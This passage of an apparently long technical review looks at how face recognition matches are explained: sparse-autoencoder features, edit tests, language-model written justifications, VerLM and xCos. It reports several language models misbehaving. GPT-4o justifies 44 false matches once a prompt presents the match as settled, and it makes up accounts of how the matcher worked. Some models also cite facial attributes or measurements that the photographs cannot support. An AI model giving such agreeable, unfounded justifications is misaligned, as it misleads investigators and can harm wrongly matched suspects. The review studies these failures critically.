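| Bindi (a dot on the forehead) | AdaFace | 88.8% |
| Overweight | AdaFace | 59.6% |
| Squinting | SwinFace | 24.7% |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace | 19.1% |
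| Large forehead | SwinFace | 16.9% |

Rot and colleagues correctly report that a majority of respondents agreed with them on most features, but this is mainly a result about AdaFace, since three of the four SwinFace features in the table fell below 25%. The team also decided whether each answer matched the name they had given the feature, and recruited respondents from their research groups and social circles. Even an agreement rate of 98.9% shows only that the name is plausible and that people see the same pattern in the photographs. The matcher may not use the feature for the purpose its name suggests.

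Some features may also respond partly to particular people. The 256 strongest photographs for the bindi feature showed only 41 people, and 92 of the photographs were of the same person. The feature for older men with beards had 77 photographs of one man. The feature for bald white men is less likely to depend on individuals, because its photographs came from 246 different people.

### What happened when the beards were removed

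To test the names more directly, Rot and colleagues edited photographs to remove the trait. They made 62 pairs of original and edited images for the bindi and 16 pairs for each of four other features.

| Trait removed | Feature strength before | Feature strength after | Cosine between the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Baldness | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
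| Eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

This is good evidence that the features respond to the traits they are named after. Removing the beard switched off the beard feature, which would be unlikely if the feature stood for something else.

Rot and colleagues also claim that in most cases the edit switched off only the named feature, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The number of active features usually fell by about one, for example from 942 to 941 when they removed a baseball cap, but it would also fall by one if 200 features switched off and 199 others switched on. In a TopK autoencoder, the number can hardly change because the design fixes how many features are active.

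The last column of the table suggests that many features did change. The templates of the bindi photographs had an average length of about 24.8, because AdaFace's templates are not scaled to length one before this comparison. To turn such a template far enough to give a cosine of 0.58, an edit has to move it by at least

24.8 × √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 20.2

The bindi feature's strength fell by only 1.34. That drop could account for the whole change in the template only if the feature's direction in the dictionary had a length of about 15, but autoencoders usually keep these directions at a length of about one. This calculation uses the paper's average values but does not appear in the paper. It implies that most of the change came from other features.

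The editing software may have altered other parts of the face, or a missing bindi may affect many features at once. Either way, the bindi feature describes only a small part of the edit's effect on the template. Likewise, an analyst could not use the beard feature alone to predict how shaving would affect a match.

### SCOUT: naming features automatically

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, August 2026) starts with a name and uses software to find the matching feature. The paper builds on the earlier FaceMINT work but is not an independent check of it, because four of *SCOUT*'s five authors worked on both.

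Suppose that an analyst wants to find baldness. The analyst writes a few phrases that fit it, such as "visible scalp", and a few that do not, such as "thick hair". CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a picture fits a text, then picks the 1,024 photographs that fit baldness best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. For every feature, the software calculates

selectivity = share of bald photographs that activate it − share of the others that activate it

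A feature that is active on 70% of the bald photographs and 5% of the others scores 0.65. The software keeps the ten most selective features and, for each one, takes the 10,000 photographs that activate it most strongly, counting each person only once. It accepts a feature if CLIP classifies at least 80% of those people as bald.

This worked for baldness in all four matchers that Todorov and colleagues tested, which included convolutional networks and transformers. But the method can only find what somebody asks for. If two photographs matched because of similar lighting and nobody had written a phrase about lighting, the method would miss that reason. CLIP's mistakes also carry over into the names, and checking the names with CLIP may not reveal those mistakes.

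Todorov and colleagues used template inversion to show what a feature does. In this method, a network reconstructs a picture of a face from a template. When they moved templates along the baldness direction and reconstructed the faces, CLIP rated the new faces as balder, based on phrases that had played no part in choosing the feature. They repeated the test for four other traits with a second inversion network, and the two networks' pictures changed in the same way, though by different amounts.

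Such pictures are useful for inspecting a feature, but they are not photographs of anyone. An inversion network learns from other faces what a face with a given template usually looks like. If it gives the thief a receding hairline, it may have taken that detail from those faces rather than from the shop camera's still.

### Does an unchanged decision mean that a feature is irrelevant?

Todorov and colleagues also moved only one template in each matching LFW pair along every direction in each dictionary and checked whether the pair still matched. They had set the threshold beforehand to give an FMR of 1%.

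The worst direction for any matcher raised the FNMR from 0.23% to 0.73%, or about 15 extra errors among LFW's 3,000 matching pairs. Todorov and colleagues conclude that verification remained essentially unchanged. That is fair for these photographs at this threshold, although the error rate tripled. However, the result is weaker evidence about the features than it seems.

The edit adds a feature's direction d, scaled to length one, to the template x and then scales the result back to length one:

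x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

The test set the strength of the edit, α, to 1. This is a very large edit, because the added direction d is as long as the template itself. Suppose d is perpendicular to both templates in a pair, and so unrelated to either face. Adding d to one template leaves their dot product unchanged but makes the edited template √2 times as long. Scaling that template back to its original length divides the match score by √2, which lowers it by about 29%.

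Now suppose that both faces already have the feature, and that each template has a cosine of 0.3 with its direction. A score of 0.70 then becomes

(0.70 + 0.30) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.62

The same score falls to 0.49 with the unrelated direction. So adding a feature the two faces share appears less disruptive than adding one neither has. The test adds a trait to a face, but an investigator would want to know what happens when a trait disappears.

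Neither edit changes the decision if the threshold is low enough. Rot and colleagues give 0.25 as the recognition threshold for AdaFace. At that threshold, a 29% cut breaks a match only if the original score was between 0.25 and about 0.35, and easy photographs like those in LFW probably produce few such scores. But the thief's score of 0.46 would fall to 0.33, below his system's threshold of 0.40. Adding almost any unrelated direction would break that match, so someone could use the edit as false evidence that the match depended on baseball caps.

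An FMR of 1% is also far too high for searching a large gallery. At stricter settings, more true matches lie close to the threshold. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, tested an ArcFace matcher on harder photographs and found an FNMR of 1.6% at an FMR of 1%, but 10.2% at an FMR of one in a million. The same edits could therefore cause a police search to miss many more true matches.

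Todorov and colleagues do not report a false match rate after the edits, which would be at least as important to a suspect. Take two strangers with a score of 0.05, and suppose that the second man's template has a cosine of 0.4 with the beard direction. Adding that direction to the first man's template, which we assume is perpendicular to it, gives

(0.05 + 0.40) / √2 ≈ 0.32

which is above AdaFace's threshold. If the software added the same direction to both men's templates, and it was perpendicular to both, their score would be (0.05 + 1) / 2, or about 0.53. None of these calculations appears in the paper, but they follow directly from its formula. They show how a direction could cause false matches even if true matches survived the edit.

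### Which features make up the score?

An analyst could instead calculate how much each feature contributed to one particular match. None of these papers does this, but the algebra is short. Write each template as the part that the autoencoder rebuilds plus a remainder that it misses:

a = Σ uᵢdᵢ + r and b = Σ vⱼdⱼ + q

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the strengths of the features in the two photographs, dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions, and r and q are the remainders. The decoder's constant offset counts as one more feature, always present with a strength of 1. If both templates have length one, multiplying them gives

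score = Σ Σ uᵢvⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) + error

where the error collects every product that involves a remainder. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each photograph. For templates of other lengths, we divide the total by the product of the two lengths.

Suppose that the autoencoder finds only two features in the photographs of the two bearded men, beards and heavy eyebrows, and ignore the offset. Their directions overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.2:

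| First man | Second man | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| beard | beard | 0.50 × 0.40 × 1 | 0.20 |
| eyebrows | eyebrows | 0.25 × 0.40 × 1 | 0.10 |
| beard | eyebrows | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
| eyebrows | beard | 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| remainder | remainder | | 0.10 |
| **Match score** | | | **0.46** |

Removing the beard feature from both templates eliminates three of these rows and leaves a score of 0.20. Rescaling the shortened templates to length one raises the score to about 0.27, if the remainders are perpendicular to both features. This is well below the threshold of 0.40, so the match in this invented case depends on the beard feature. The table also shows that the first man's beard raises the score slightly by overlapping with the second man's eyebrows. A heatmap would not show this overlap, which no examiner would recognise as a resemblance.

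With real autoencoders, the remainder is the main difficulty. SCOUT reports the cosine between the original and rebuilt templates, and its square is the share of the template's squared length that the features can explain. For one AdaFace model, the average cosine is 0.774, so the features can explain about 60% (0.774²) and leave about 40% unexplained. The table shows the same calculation for the other autoencoders, and its pair counts exclude the offset.

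| Autoencoder and matcher | Active features per template | Cosine with original | Unexplained | Feature pairs per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, AdaFace (convolutional) | 32 | 0.774 | 40% | 1,024 |
| SCOUT, AdaFace (transformer) | 32 | 0.810 | 34% | 1,024 |
| SCOUT, ArcFace | 32 | 0.769 | 41% | 1,024 |
| SCOUT, Swin | 32 | 0.828 | 31% | 1,024 |
| FaceMINT, AdaFace | 400 | 0.9998 | 0.04% | 160,000 |
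| FaceMINT, SwinFace | 200 | 1.0000 | about 0% | 40,000 |

Todorov and colleagues describe SCOUT's reconstruction error as low, at 0.0008 for the first model. This appears to be an average over the 512 numbers in the template, since multiplying it by 512 gives about 0.41, which agrees with the 40% in the table. They say they wanted a compact dictionary for finding traits, not an accurate copy. The dictionary suits that purpose but is much less suitable for explaining a match. If 40% of each template is missing, the product of the two missing parts alone could contribute anything from −0.40 to +0.40 to the score. For a pair that scores 0.46, that could be most of the score.

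Nobody knows whether the missing part matters for identity. Matching people using only the rebuilt templates and measuring the drop in accuracy would be a simple test, but the paper does not include it.

FaceMINT's autoencoders capture almost everything, but an explanation with 160,000 feature pairs is hardly better than the 512 products that make up the score, and most of the features have no name. An analyst could list only the largest contributions, as long as the list also showed the total of everything left out. Otherwise a reviewer might see "beard, 0.20" at the top and not realise that thousands of small unnamed terms together contributed more.

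### Present, changeable or responsible?

These experiments support three different claims about a feature:

- It is present in the template.
- Someone can change it and see an effect.
- It caused this match.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a similar distinction for neural networks in general. They warn that information can be readable from a network without the network using it, and that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

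For the two bearded men, an active beard feature in both templates establishes the first claim. The second is true if strengthening the feature makes the reconstructed faces more bearded. Neither result shows whether the men would still match without the feature. To support the third claim, an analyst would have to remove the beard feature from both templates and see the score fall below the threshold. Removing other features of similar strength should lower the score less. Otherwise, the fall might not be specific to beards.

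FaceMINT's image edits are good evidence for the first claim, and SCOUT's interventions support the second. Neither paper tests an actual false match by removing the feature that supposedly caused it.

Testing a feature in the template is easier than testing one in the middle of a network. When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts can compensate, as Hu and colleagues note, so the effect of the removal may look smaller than it should. Once the template has been computed, a matcher only multiplies and adds, so an analyst can calculate exactly how removing a feature changes the score.

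This exactness applies only to the last step. Suppose removing the beard feature breaks the match, but a dark scarf in one photograph had activated the feature. The calculation would still be correct, but the conclusion that the match depends on the beard would be wrong. Only changing the photograph, such as by covering the scarf, could reveal the mistake.

### Following a feature back through the network

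To explain why a feature is active, researchers would have to trace it back through the earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the result a circuit, a map of how the network's components interact to produce a behaviour. A circuit for the beard feature might show one group of components detecting coarse texture, another locating the chin, and a third combining the two. It would also show whether a scarf could activate the same components.

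No circuit-level account of a face match appears to have been published. FaceMINT's software can attach an autoencoder to any layer, but its named features come from finished templates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. It also reports that changing internal values one at a time gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of computation, while faster methods give more approximate answers. In a face match, two photographs pass through the network, so a full account would have to trace the important features in both.

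### Would another training run find the same features?

An explanation in court should not depend on the random numbers used to train an autoencoder. There is good evidence that different matchers arrange faces in similar ways, but much less evidence that autoencoders find the same features.

McNeely-White and colleagues compared ten matchers that differed in design, training photographs or training method. Templates from different matchers cannot normally be compared, so the researchers calculated a rotation to align one matcher's templates with another's. At an FMR of 1%, the average FNMR was 4% when both templates came from the same matcher and 9% when one came from a different matcher and was rotated. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible linear mapping, which can also stretch the space, reduced the average to 5%. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020)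 had earlier applied linear mappings to four face networks.

So matchers seem to learn nearly the same overall arrangement of faces. But two autoencoders can describe that arrangement with different dictionaries, because 8,192 directions in a space of 512 dimensions can be combined in many ways to build nearly the same template. One dictionary might have a single feature for older men with beards, while another might have separate features for age and facial hair. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can vary between independently trained autoencoders, even when the larger subspaces they cover stay the same.

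There is little evidence that autoencoders find the same concepts in different face matchers, or in repeated training runs on one matcher. Rot and colleagues write that AdaFace and SwinFace share many concepts, but none of the eight names they list for one matcher appears in the list for the other. SCOUT found a baldness feature in four matchers, which is stronger evidence, but the software was searching for baldness each time. Neither paper reports training several autoencoders on the same matcher from different random starting points and comparing the results.

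Such a comparison would be quick, since SCOUT's autoencoders take about 20 minutes to train. Until someone does it, two experts could analyse the same match with the same matcher and disagree in good faith about what caused the score. One might attribute 0.20 of the score to "older men, beards", while the other might divide that 0.20 between "grey hair" and "wide jaw".

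## Can a language model explain a match in words?

Suppose the investigator's software printed this sentence next to the score of 0.46: "Both men have a broad forehead, heavy eyebrows and a similar nose." Anyone can understand that, whereas a heatmap or list of template features takes some training to read. Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can write such sentences about any two faces. But even if the sentence is true, it may have nothing to do with how the matcher scored the faces.

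### What the language model has to go on

Researchers have combined language models with face recognition in three main ways, which differ in what the language model receives.

| Arrangement | What the language model receives | Could the text describe the matcher's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| It compares the faces itself | the two photographs | no |
| It justifies the matcher's result | the photographs and the match score, sometimes also the decision | no, apart from repeating the result |
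| It reads the matcher's templates | the two templates | in principle, if training teaches it to |

A language model that compares the photographs itself can at most describe its own comparison, which may be much worse than the matcher's. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found *FaceLLM*, a language model specialised in faces, the most accurate of the models it compared. FaceLLM's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are the same, was 5.13% on a benchmark with about 20 images or video frames per template. It was 29.46% on another benchmark with between three and four images per template. Guessing would give 50%. An investigator may have only one image, such as a still from a shop camera.

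Giving the language model the match score adds only a single number, and nobody could work out from that number what produced it. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes a more promising version, in which small language models receive the score and a table of how much each facial region contributed to it. The text can then be as faithful as the table, and a reviewer can check each sentence against a row. But the text also inherits the table's faults, such as giving two regions a contribution of zero because each can substitute for the other.

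### Correct answers on difficult photographs

The most direct study of these texts is *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026). It used 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, a benchmark for surveillance video, half of them showing the same person. (In an earlier paper, the same three researchers and a colleague counted only 4,489 same-person pairs in this part of the benchmark, so it is unclear how they arrived at 5,000.) The pairs are still photographs, and the main difficulty is extreme differences in pose, such as a profile against a frontal view.

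The researchers gave the pairs to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is a current model any more. They varied how much help the prompt contained:

- only the two photographs
- the photographs and match scores
- the photographs, match scores and decisions, with each matcher's threshold set for an FMR of 0.01%

The scores came from six matchers, including ArcFace and AdaFace, or, in one version, from a single strong matcher, KPRPE. The language model had to list similarities and differences and answer "match", "non-match" or "uncertain".

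Given the six scores, GPT-4o answered correctly for 69.0% of same-person pairs and 76.9% of different-person pairs. When it was also given the decisions, these figures rose to 75.1% and 98.6%. Gemini, given both scores and decisions, was correct for 95.9% of same-person pairs and 91.2% of different-person pairs, but it declared a match for 6.1% of the different-person pairs. A commercial matcher, which wrote no explanations, was correct for 99.69% and 100%.

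Those figures allow a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Gemini answered "match" for 95.9% of same-person pairs and 6.1% of different-person pairs, so a "match" answer multiplies the odds that the two people are the same by about 16 (95.9 / 6.1). In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, AdaFace accepted 92.85% of same-person pairs on the same part of IJB-S at an FMR of 0.01%, which gives a ratio of about 9,300. Gemini's answer was far weaker evidence, even though its prompt included AdaFace's decision and five others. A police force that replaced the matcher's decision with Gemini's written answer would lose most of the strength of the evidence.

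Sony and colleagues report that even correct answers frequently came with explanations citing facial attributes that the photographs could not confirm. In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly matches a profile with a frontal view. Its explanation lists similar ears, eyebrows and eye shape, even though it also includes the caveat that the profile affects how well some features can be seen.

"Frequently" is hard to interpret, because the paper highlights unsupported phrases in examples but gives no rate and no procedure for deciding which phrases count as unsupported. The examples show that the problem exists, but an agency could not use them to estimate how often texts about its own cases would contain invented details. Repeating the request could also produce a different text, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which lets the wording vary between runs.

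### Measuring the strength of a text

Sony and colleagues also wanted to measure how strongly a text supports a match, and borrowed the likelihood ratio from forensic science. Their method works as follows:

1. Give a language model 13,200 pairs from another dataset, along with the correct answers, and have it explain each one.
2. Convert every explanation into a list of 1,536 numbers with a text embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together.
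3. Shorten the lists while keeping 97% of their variation.
4. Fit one probability distribution, P₀, to the texts about matching pairs and another, P₁, to the texts about non-matching pairs. Each is a blend of four bell-shaped clusters.
5. For a new text with the shortened list z, calculate Λ = P₀(z) / P₁(z).

They convert the ratio to a score between 0 and 1 with Λ / (1 + Λ). If a text is four times as probable under P₀ as under P₁, its score is 4/5, or 0.8.

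This ratio measures whether a text reads like the explanation of a true match. The distributions come from texts written with knowledge of the correct answer, so P₁ contains very few texts that argue for a match between strangers. If a language model confidently explains why two strangers are the same man, its text will resemble the explanations of true matches and get a high ratio. The ratio is therefore not suitable as evidence in a case. Sony and colleagues call it a proxy and warn that consistent texts may still contain hallucinated attributes.

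Their other measurements illustrate this. They measured how clearly the texts about matching pairs separated from those about non-matching pairs. They used the silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, and the distance ratio, which compares distances between groups with distances within them.

| Model and what it received | Silhouette | Distance ratio |
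|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the correct answer | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o, photographs only | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o, six scores | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o, six scores and decisions | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o, KPRPE's score and decision | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| Gemini, six scores and decisions | 0.24 | 1.31 |

In the paper's table, supplying match scores alone worsens the separation on all five reported measures, although the paper states that scores improve it. Only adding the decisions improves it. The simplest explanation is that a model given a clear decision writes text that agrees with it, which would separate the texts even if the model observed the faces no better.

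### Justifying the matcher's mistakes

*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, the earlier comparison by the same group, is more favourable to written explanations but also contains the best evidence against giving the language model a verdict. It used 200 pairs of photographs from LFW, 50 for each combination of AdaFace's decision and the truth. GPT-4o explained every pair under three prompts. One named AdaFace, gave its score and decision, and asked for the reason behind the decision. Another gave the score and attributed it to "a face recognition model". The last asked only whether the photographs showed the same person. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's answers were correct.

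| AdaFace's decision | Score and decision | Score only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o could tell apart the strangers in all 50 pairs that AdaFace had confused, but it supported the false match in 44 cases when the prompt presented the match as settled. It often listed real differences, such as eye spacing or jaw width, and declared a match anyway. In those 44 cases, a reviewer seeking a second opinion would have received a justification of the false match.

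GPT-4o also made up accounts of how AdaFace worked. For one false match, it wrote that AdaFace had aligned the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions while ignoring the hair, the lighting and a cap. This explanation is plausible because it describes what someone might expect a face recognition system to do, but it could be faithful only by luck, since GPT-4o had received only the score and the decision.

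The paper nevertheless concludes that GPT-4o can provide useful explanations, mainly because its answers were correct under the neutral prompt. The table above is labelled as the accuracy of explanations, but it counts correct verdicts. The perfect result is also less impressive than it looks, because some of AdaFace's errors arose when the software cropped the wrong face. That mistake is easy to notice in a full photograph, and noticing it is little evidence that GPT-4o can compare two similar faces.

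On IJB-S, the researchers chose 2,000 same-person pairs that AdaFace scored low and 2,000 different-person pairs that it scored high. GPT-4o judged 74.45% of the pairs correctly, counting 221 refusals as errors, compared with 58.60% for Grok-4 and 41.98% for AdaFace. But AdaFace got every different-person pair wrong because of how the researchers had chosen them, and its overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Grok-4 recognised only 25.90% of the different-person pairs as different people. When the researchers combined the language models' scores with AdaFace's on a broader sample, accuracy did not improve.

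Some of the explanations contain measurements that look like forensic work. Grok-4 explained one pair by estimating the nasal index, the width of the eyes as a percentage of the face, and a difference of about 20% in the crow's feet. The prompt had not asked for measurements, and the paper does not check them against the photographs. A juror could easily mistake these figures for the results of an examination.

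### VerLM and its textbook

VerLM has the best chance of describing a matcher, because its language model receives a face recognition network's two templates instead of photographs. Added layers convert the templates into a form the language model can process and help it compare them. The language model, a version of GPT-2, then writes the verdict and the reasons.

Whether the reasons come from the templates depends on what VerLM learned to write. Hannan and colleagues trained it on 79,771 pairs of photographs whose explanations were themselves the work of a language model. Llama 3.2 first described each face separately. It then received the two descriptions and the correct answer, and condensed them into a paragraph explaining why the faces did or did not match. The researchers write that human annotators later verified the explanations, but do not describe how. Since Llama had no access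 to the templates, even a perfect imitation of its paragraphs would reproduce Llama's reasons for an answer it already knew. (Llama is not the only language model to have written such material. For *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) had ChatGPT generate the training questions and answers.)

Hannan and colleagues judged VerLM's explanations by their similarity to Llama's, using three measures that compare words, short phrases and meanings. VerLM beat a simpler model on all three, for instance by 0.904 to 0.888 on meaning. None of the measures uses the photographs or the templates, so a text could score well even if it misdescribed the eyes in the photographs.

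The paper's appendix suggests that this happens. One pair shows a bald man with "piercing blue eyes", according to Llama. VerLM attributes dark brown eyes to him and notes a slight variation in the colour and style of his hair. For two other pairs, it reports a small mole in the first image in exactly the same words, and neither of Llama's descriptions mentions a mole. The training had even included a term to discourage stock phrases:

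loss = prediction error − λ × average entropy

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, so this formula rewards variety rather than accuracy about the face.

In the last stage of training, the researchers also allowed the face recognition network to change. Its templates then differ from those of the original matcher, so an agency could not use VerLM to explain the original's matches. They also tested a version that kept the network fixed, which scored almost as well on meaning (0.902) and would be the one to investigate further. For the two bearded men, an analyst could remove the beard feature from both templates and see whether the beard disappeared from the text. The paper reports no such experiment.

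### Asking several models

If one language model invents details, using several together might correct the errors. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models (Gemma, InternVL, Ovis and Qwen). Each model compared 200,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, scored each pair and justified the score in writing. A third model then used the results from two others to make the final decision. It received the scores alone, the scores with the justifications, the scores with the photographs, or all three. Combining these four options with every choice of models gave 48 configurations.

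The best configuration, in which Gemma received everything from Qwen and InternVL, had an equal error rate of 1.06%, compared with 1.30% for Gemma alone and 5.57% for MagFace, the best dedicated matcher. But at a false match rate of 0.01%, the same configuration missed 30.52% of true matches, while AdaFace missed 6.13%. The models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it difficult to set a strict threshold.

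Even the comparison at the equal error rate is doubtful. AdaFace missed 6.05% of true matches at an FMR of 0.1% and 6.13% at 0.01%, so about 6% of matching pairs failed almost regardless of the threshold. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, it missed less than 1% on LFW at an FMR of 0.01%. AdaFace probably did worse here because the cropping software chose the wrong face in photographs of several people, whereas the language models received whole photographs.

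Adding the justifications hardly changed the error rates. The lowest was 1.17% with scores alone and 1.22% with scores and justifications. When the third model also had the photographs, these figures were 1.08% and 1.06%. Estrada-Real and colleagues argue that the texts are valuable for other reasons. They assessed the texts by reading selected cases, including each model's most confident errors, and checking whether each text referred to visible features, was specific, compared the faces, expressed appropriate doubt and avoided invented details. They rejected automatic scoring against a reference text because nobody knows the one correct explanation for a pair of faces. This reason is stronger than any given for automatic scoring in VerLM's evaluation, but a few selected cases cannot show how often the texts are wrong.

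They did find one practical use for the justifications. In photographs of several people, a justification sometimes showed that a model had compared the wrong person, and the deciding model could then correct the error. But Ovis once introduced such an error by comparing two people within the first photograph. It gave them a score of 0.9 and averaged this with the other models' scores of 0.0 and 0.1 to get 0.33.

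In another case, more worrying for an investigator, Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92 and generated an explanation that their eyes, noses and mouths were nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues considered the text specific and grounded in the photographs. Every feature it mentioned may have been similar, but the verdict was still wrong. Checking the text for invented details would not have caught this false match.

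### Right answer, wrong evidence

Systems that detect fake faces can fail in the opposite way, giving the right verdict but the wrong reasons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this "correct-answer, wrong-evidence" in *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*. They studied systems that decide whether a face image is genuine or manipulated and describe the visible signs. On a standard set of manipulated videos, one existing system was right 98.79% of the time but had a wrong-evidence rate of 50.4%. Another was right 99.05% of the time but had a wrong-evidence rate of 38.5%.

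Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the training texts. These often describe how somebody made the fake, for example by blending a new face in along the jawline, even when the image is too coarse to show it. The system learns to report a blended jawline because the texts for such fakes usually mention one.

As part of their remedy, they check before training whether each phrase depends on the image. They hide the parts of the image most relevant to the phrase, separately hide an equal number of the least relevant parts, and compare how probable the phrase remains. If hiding the relevant parts doesn't lower the probability more, the phrase probably doesn't depend on the image, and they give it little weight in training. With this and a second check on the annotations, the wrong-evidence rate fell to 21.6%, and accuracy was 99.12%.

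These numbers do not apply to face matching. A forgery detector looks for traces of a known manipulation in one image, and there is no comparable record of what makes two photographs match. But VerLM's training has the same weakness, because Llama was given the answer when it wrote the explanations. Zhou and colleagues warn that a system trained this way tends to memorise a stock explanation for each answer, which would explain why the blue-eyed man was described as having brown eyes.

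## Does a matcher designed to be interpretable solve the problem?

Heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and written justifications all come after the fact. Developers build the most accurate matcher they can, and other people then try to explain it. Cynthia Rudin argues that serious decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, recommends models that people can read directly, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

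1. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
3. A person who has only the explanation cannot tell which ones.
4. In a high-stakes decision, such an error can cost somebody their liberty.
5. For most of these decisions, developers can build a model that people can read directly and that is about as accurate.

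The first two steps work well against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but less well against an answer about one pair of photographs. If hiding the eyes leaves the score unchanged, that finding is true of the pair even if the matcher is opaque. An exact explanation can also be useless, such as a list of the 512 products behind a match score. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, which for face recognition depends on which matchers exist.

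Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett have applied the argument to criminal justice. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, Garrett and Rudin (2023) list facial recognition among the fields where black boxes have spread, and say it is a mistake to assume that an opaque system must be more accurate. *The Right to a Glass Box* argues that the norm should be for all lawyers, judges and jurors to be able to fully understand any AI used in a case, and that the government should have to justify every exception. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics*, a summary from Garrett's centre, goes further and says black-box AI performs worse in settings like the criminal system.

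That may be true of a model that predicts reoffending from a few facts such as age and earlier convictions. But a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 colour values, and none of them means anything by itself. *From understanding to justifying* takes the opposite view to Garrett and Rudin. Courts came to accept software for DNA mixtures partly because statisticians understand every parameter in it, but most forensic fields have no explainable model that can produce likelihood ratios. The paper argues that deep networks produce good likelihood ratios in biometrics, and that experts can validate these networks without being able to explain them.

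Several groups have tried to build a face matcher that is both accurate and readable.

### xCos and its 49 small comparisons

An ArcFace network ends by merging a grid of 7 by 7 cells into one template, which removes any record of where in the face a number came from. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *xCos*, took out the merging layer and kept 32 numbers for each cell. Their matcher compares each cell with the cell in the same position in the other photograph. A small additional network, which receives both grids, decides how much each comparison counts. If A_ij and B_ij are the numbers for the cell in row i and column j, and w_ij is its weight, then

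score = Σ w_ij × cos(A_ij, B_ij)

The 49 weights add up to 1. The user gets two maps, one of the cosines and one of the weights, and multiplying them cell by cell and adding the results gives the exact score. Here is an invented case with three regions instead of 49 cells:

| Region | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyes | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| mouth | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
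| forehead | −0.15 | 0.2 | −0.03 |
| **Match score** | | | **0.46** |

With equal weights, the same three similarities would give a score of 0.32, below a threshold of 0.40. The match therefore depends on the weights, and neither map shows why the eyes received half of the total weight.

The weights also have little effect on accuracy. When Lin and colleagues gave all the cells of the ArcFace version equal weight, accuracy on LFW was 99.23%, compared with 99.35% for the learned weights. Equal weights were slightly more accurate on two datasets with varied poses. Equally good matchers can apparently have very different weight maps, so a bright cell shows how this version of xCos weights a face, not which parts of faces matter in general. Lin and colleagues say that what makes a weight map good is an open question.

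The labels on the cells are a bigger problem because, although the sum is exact, nobody can be sure which part of the face each term refers to. Ozturk and colleagues point out that each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its numbers, covers the entire face. The similarity of a cell in the forehead position may therefore come from the nose. Zhang and Günther found the same fault in Grad-CAM's grid.

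The deletion and insertion tests suggest that this matters in practice. On frontal and profile pairs, xCos's own maps scored 0.354 on deletion and 0.532 on insertion, while xFace's heatmaps of an ordinary ArcFace matcher scored 0.262 and 0.805. The comparison is rough because the matchers are different. But xCos did clearly worse than a method that only covers parts of the face, which suggests that exact sums are not enough to predict what happens when pixels are removed.

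Lin and colleagues trained xCos to reproduce ArcFace's score for each pair, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 on 6,000 LFW pairs. They suggest that xCos's maps can therefore serve as one interpretation of ArcFace's result. Rudin warns against this kind of inference. The maps describe how xCos reached its score, and ArcFace may have reached a similar score from other parts of the face.

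Whether xCos reduces accuracy depends on which ArcFace model it is compared with. The published ArcFace model classified 99.83% of LFW pairs correctly, so at 99.35% xCos made almost four times as many errors. xCos did better on six of seven datasets than an ArcFace model that Lin and colleagues trained themselves under the same conditions. But that model was weak. It classified only 87.56% of frontal-profile pairs correctly, while the ArcFace model that Ozturk and colleagues trained on other data reached 99.27%. The experiment therefore shows only that the xCos design did not hurt a weak matcher, and an agency would want to know whether it hurts a strong one.

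### Matching patches by earth mover's distance

xCos compares only cells in the same position, which is a disadvantage when one face is turned or badly cropped. Phan and Nguyen (2021), in *DeepFace-EMD*, let any patch of one face match any patch of the other. They borrowed the earth mover's distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one set of heaps of earth into another. Each patch of the probe is a heap, its weight is the amount of earth, and each patch of the candidate's photograph is a hole to fill. With ArcFace, there are 64 patches in each image.

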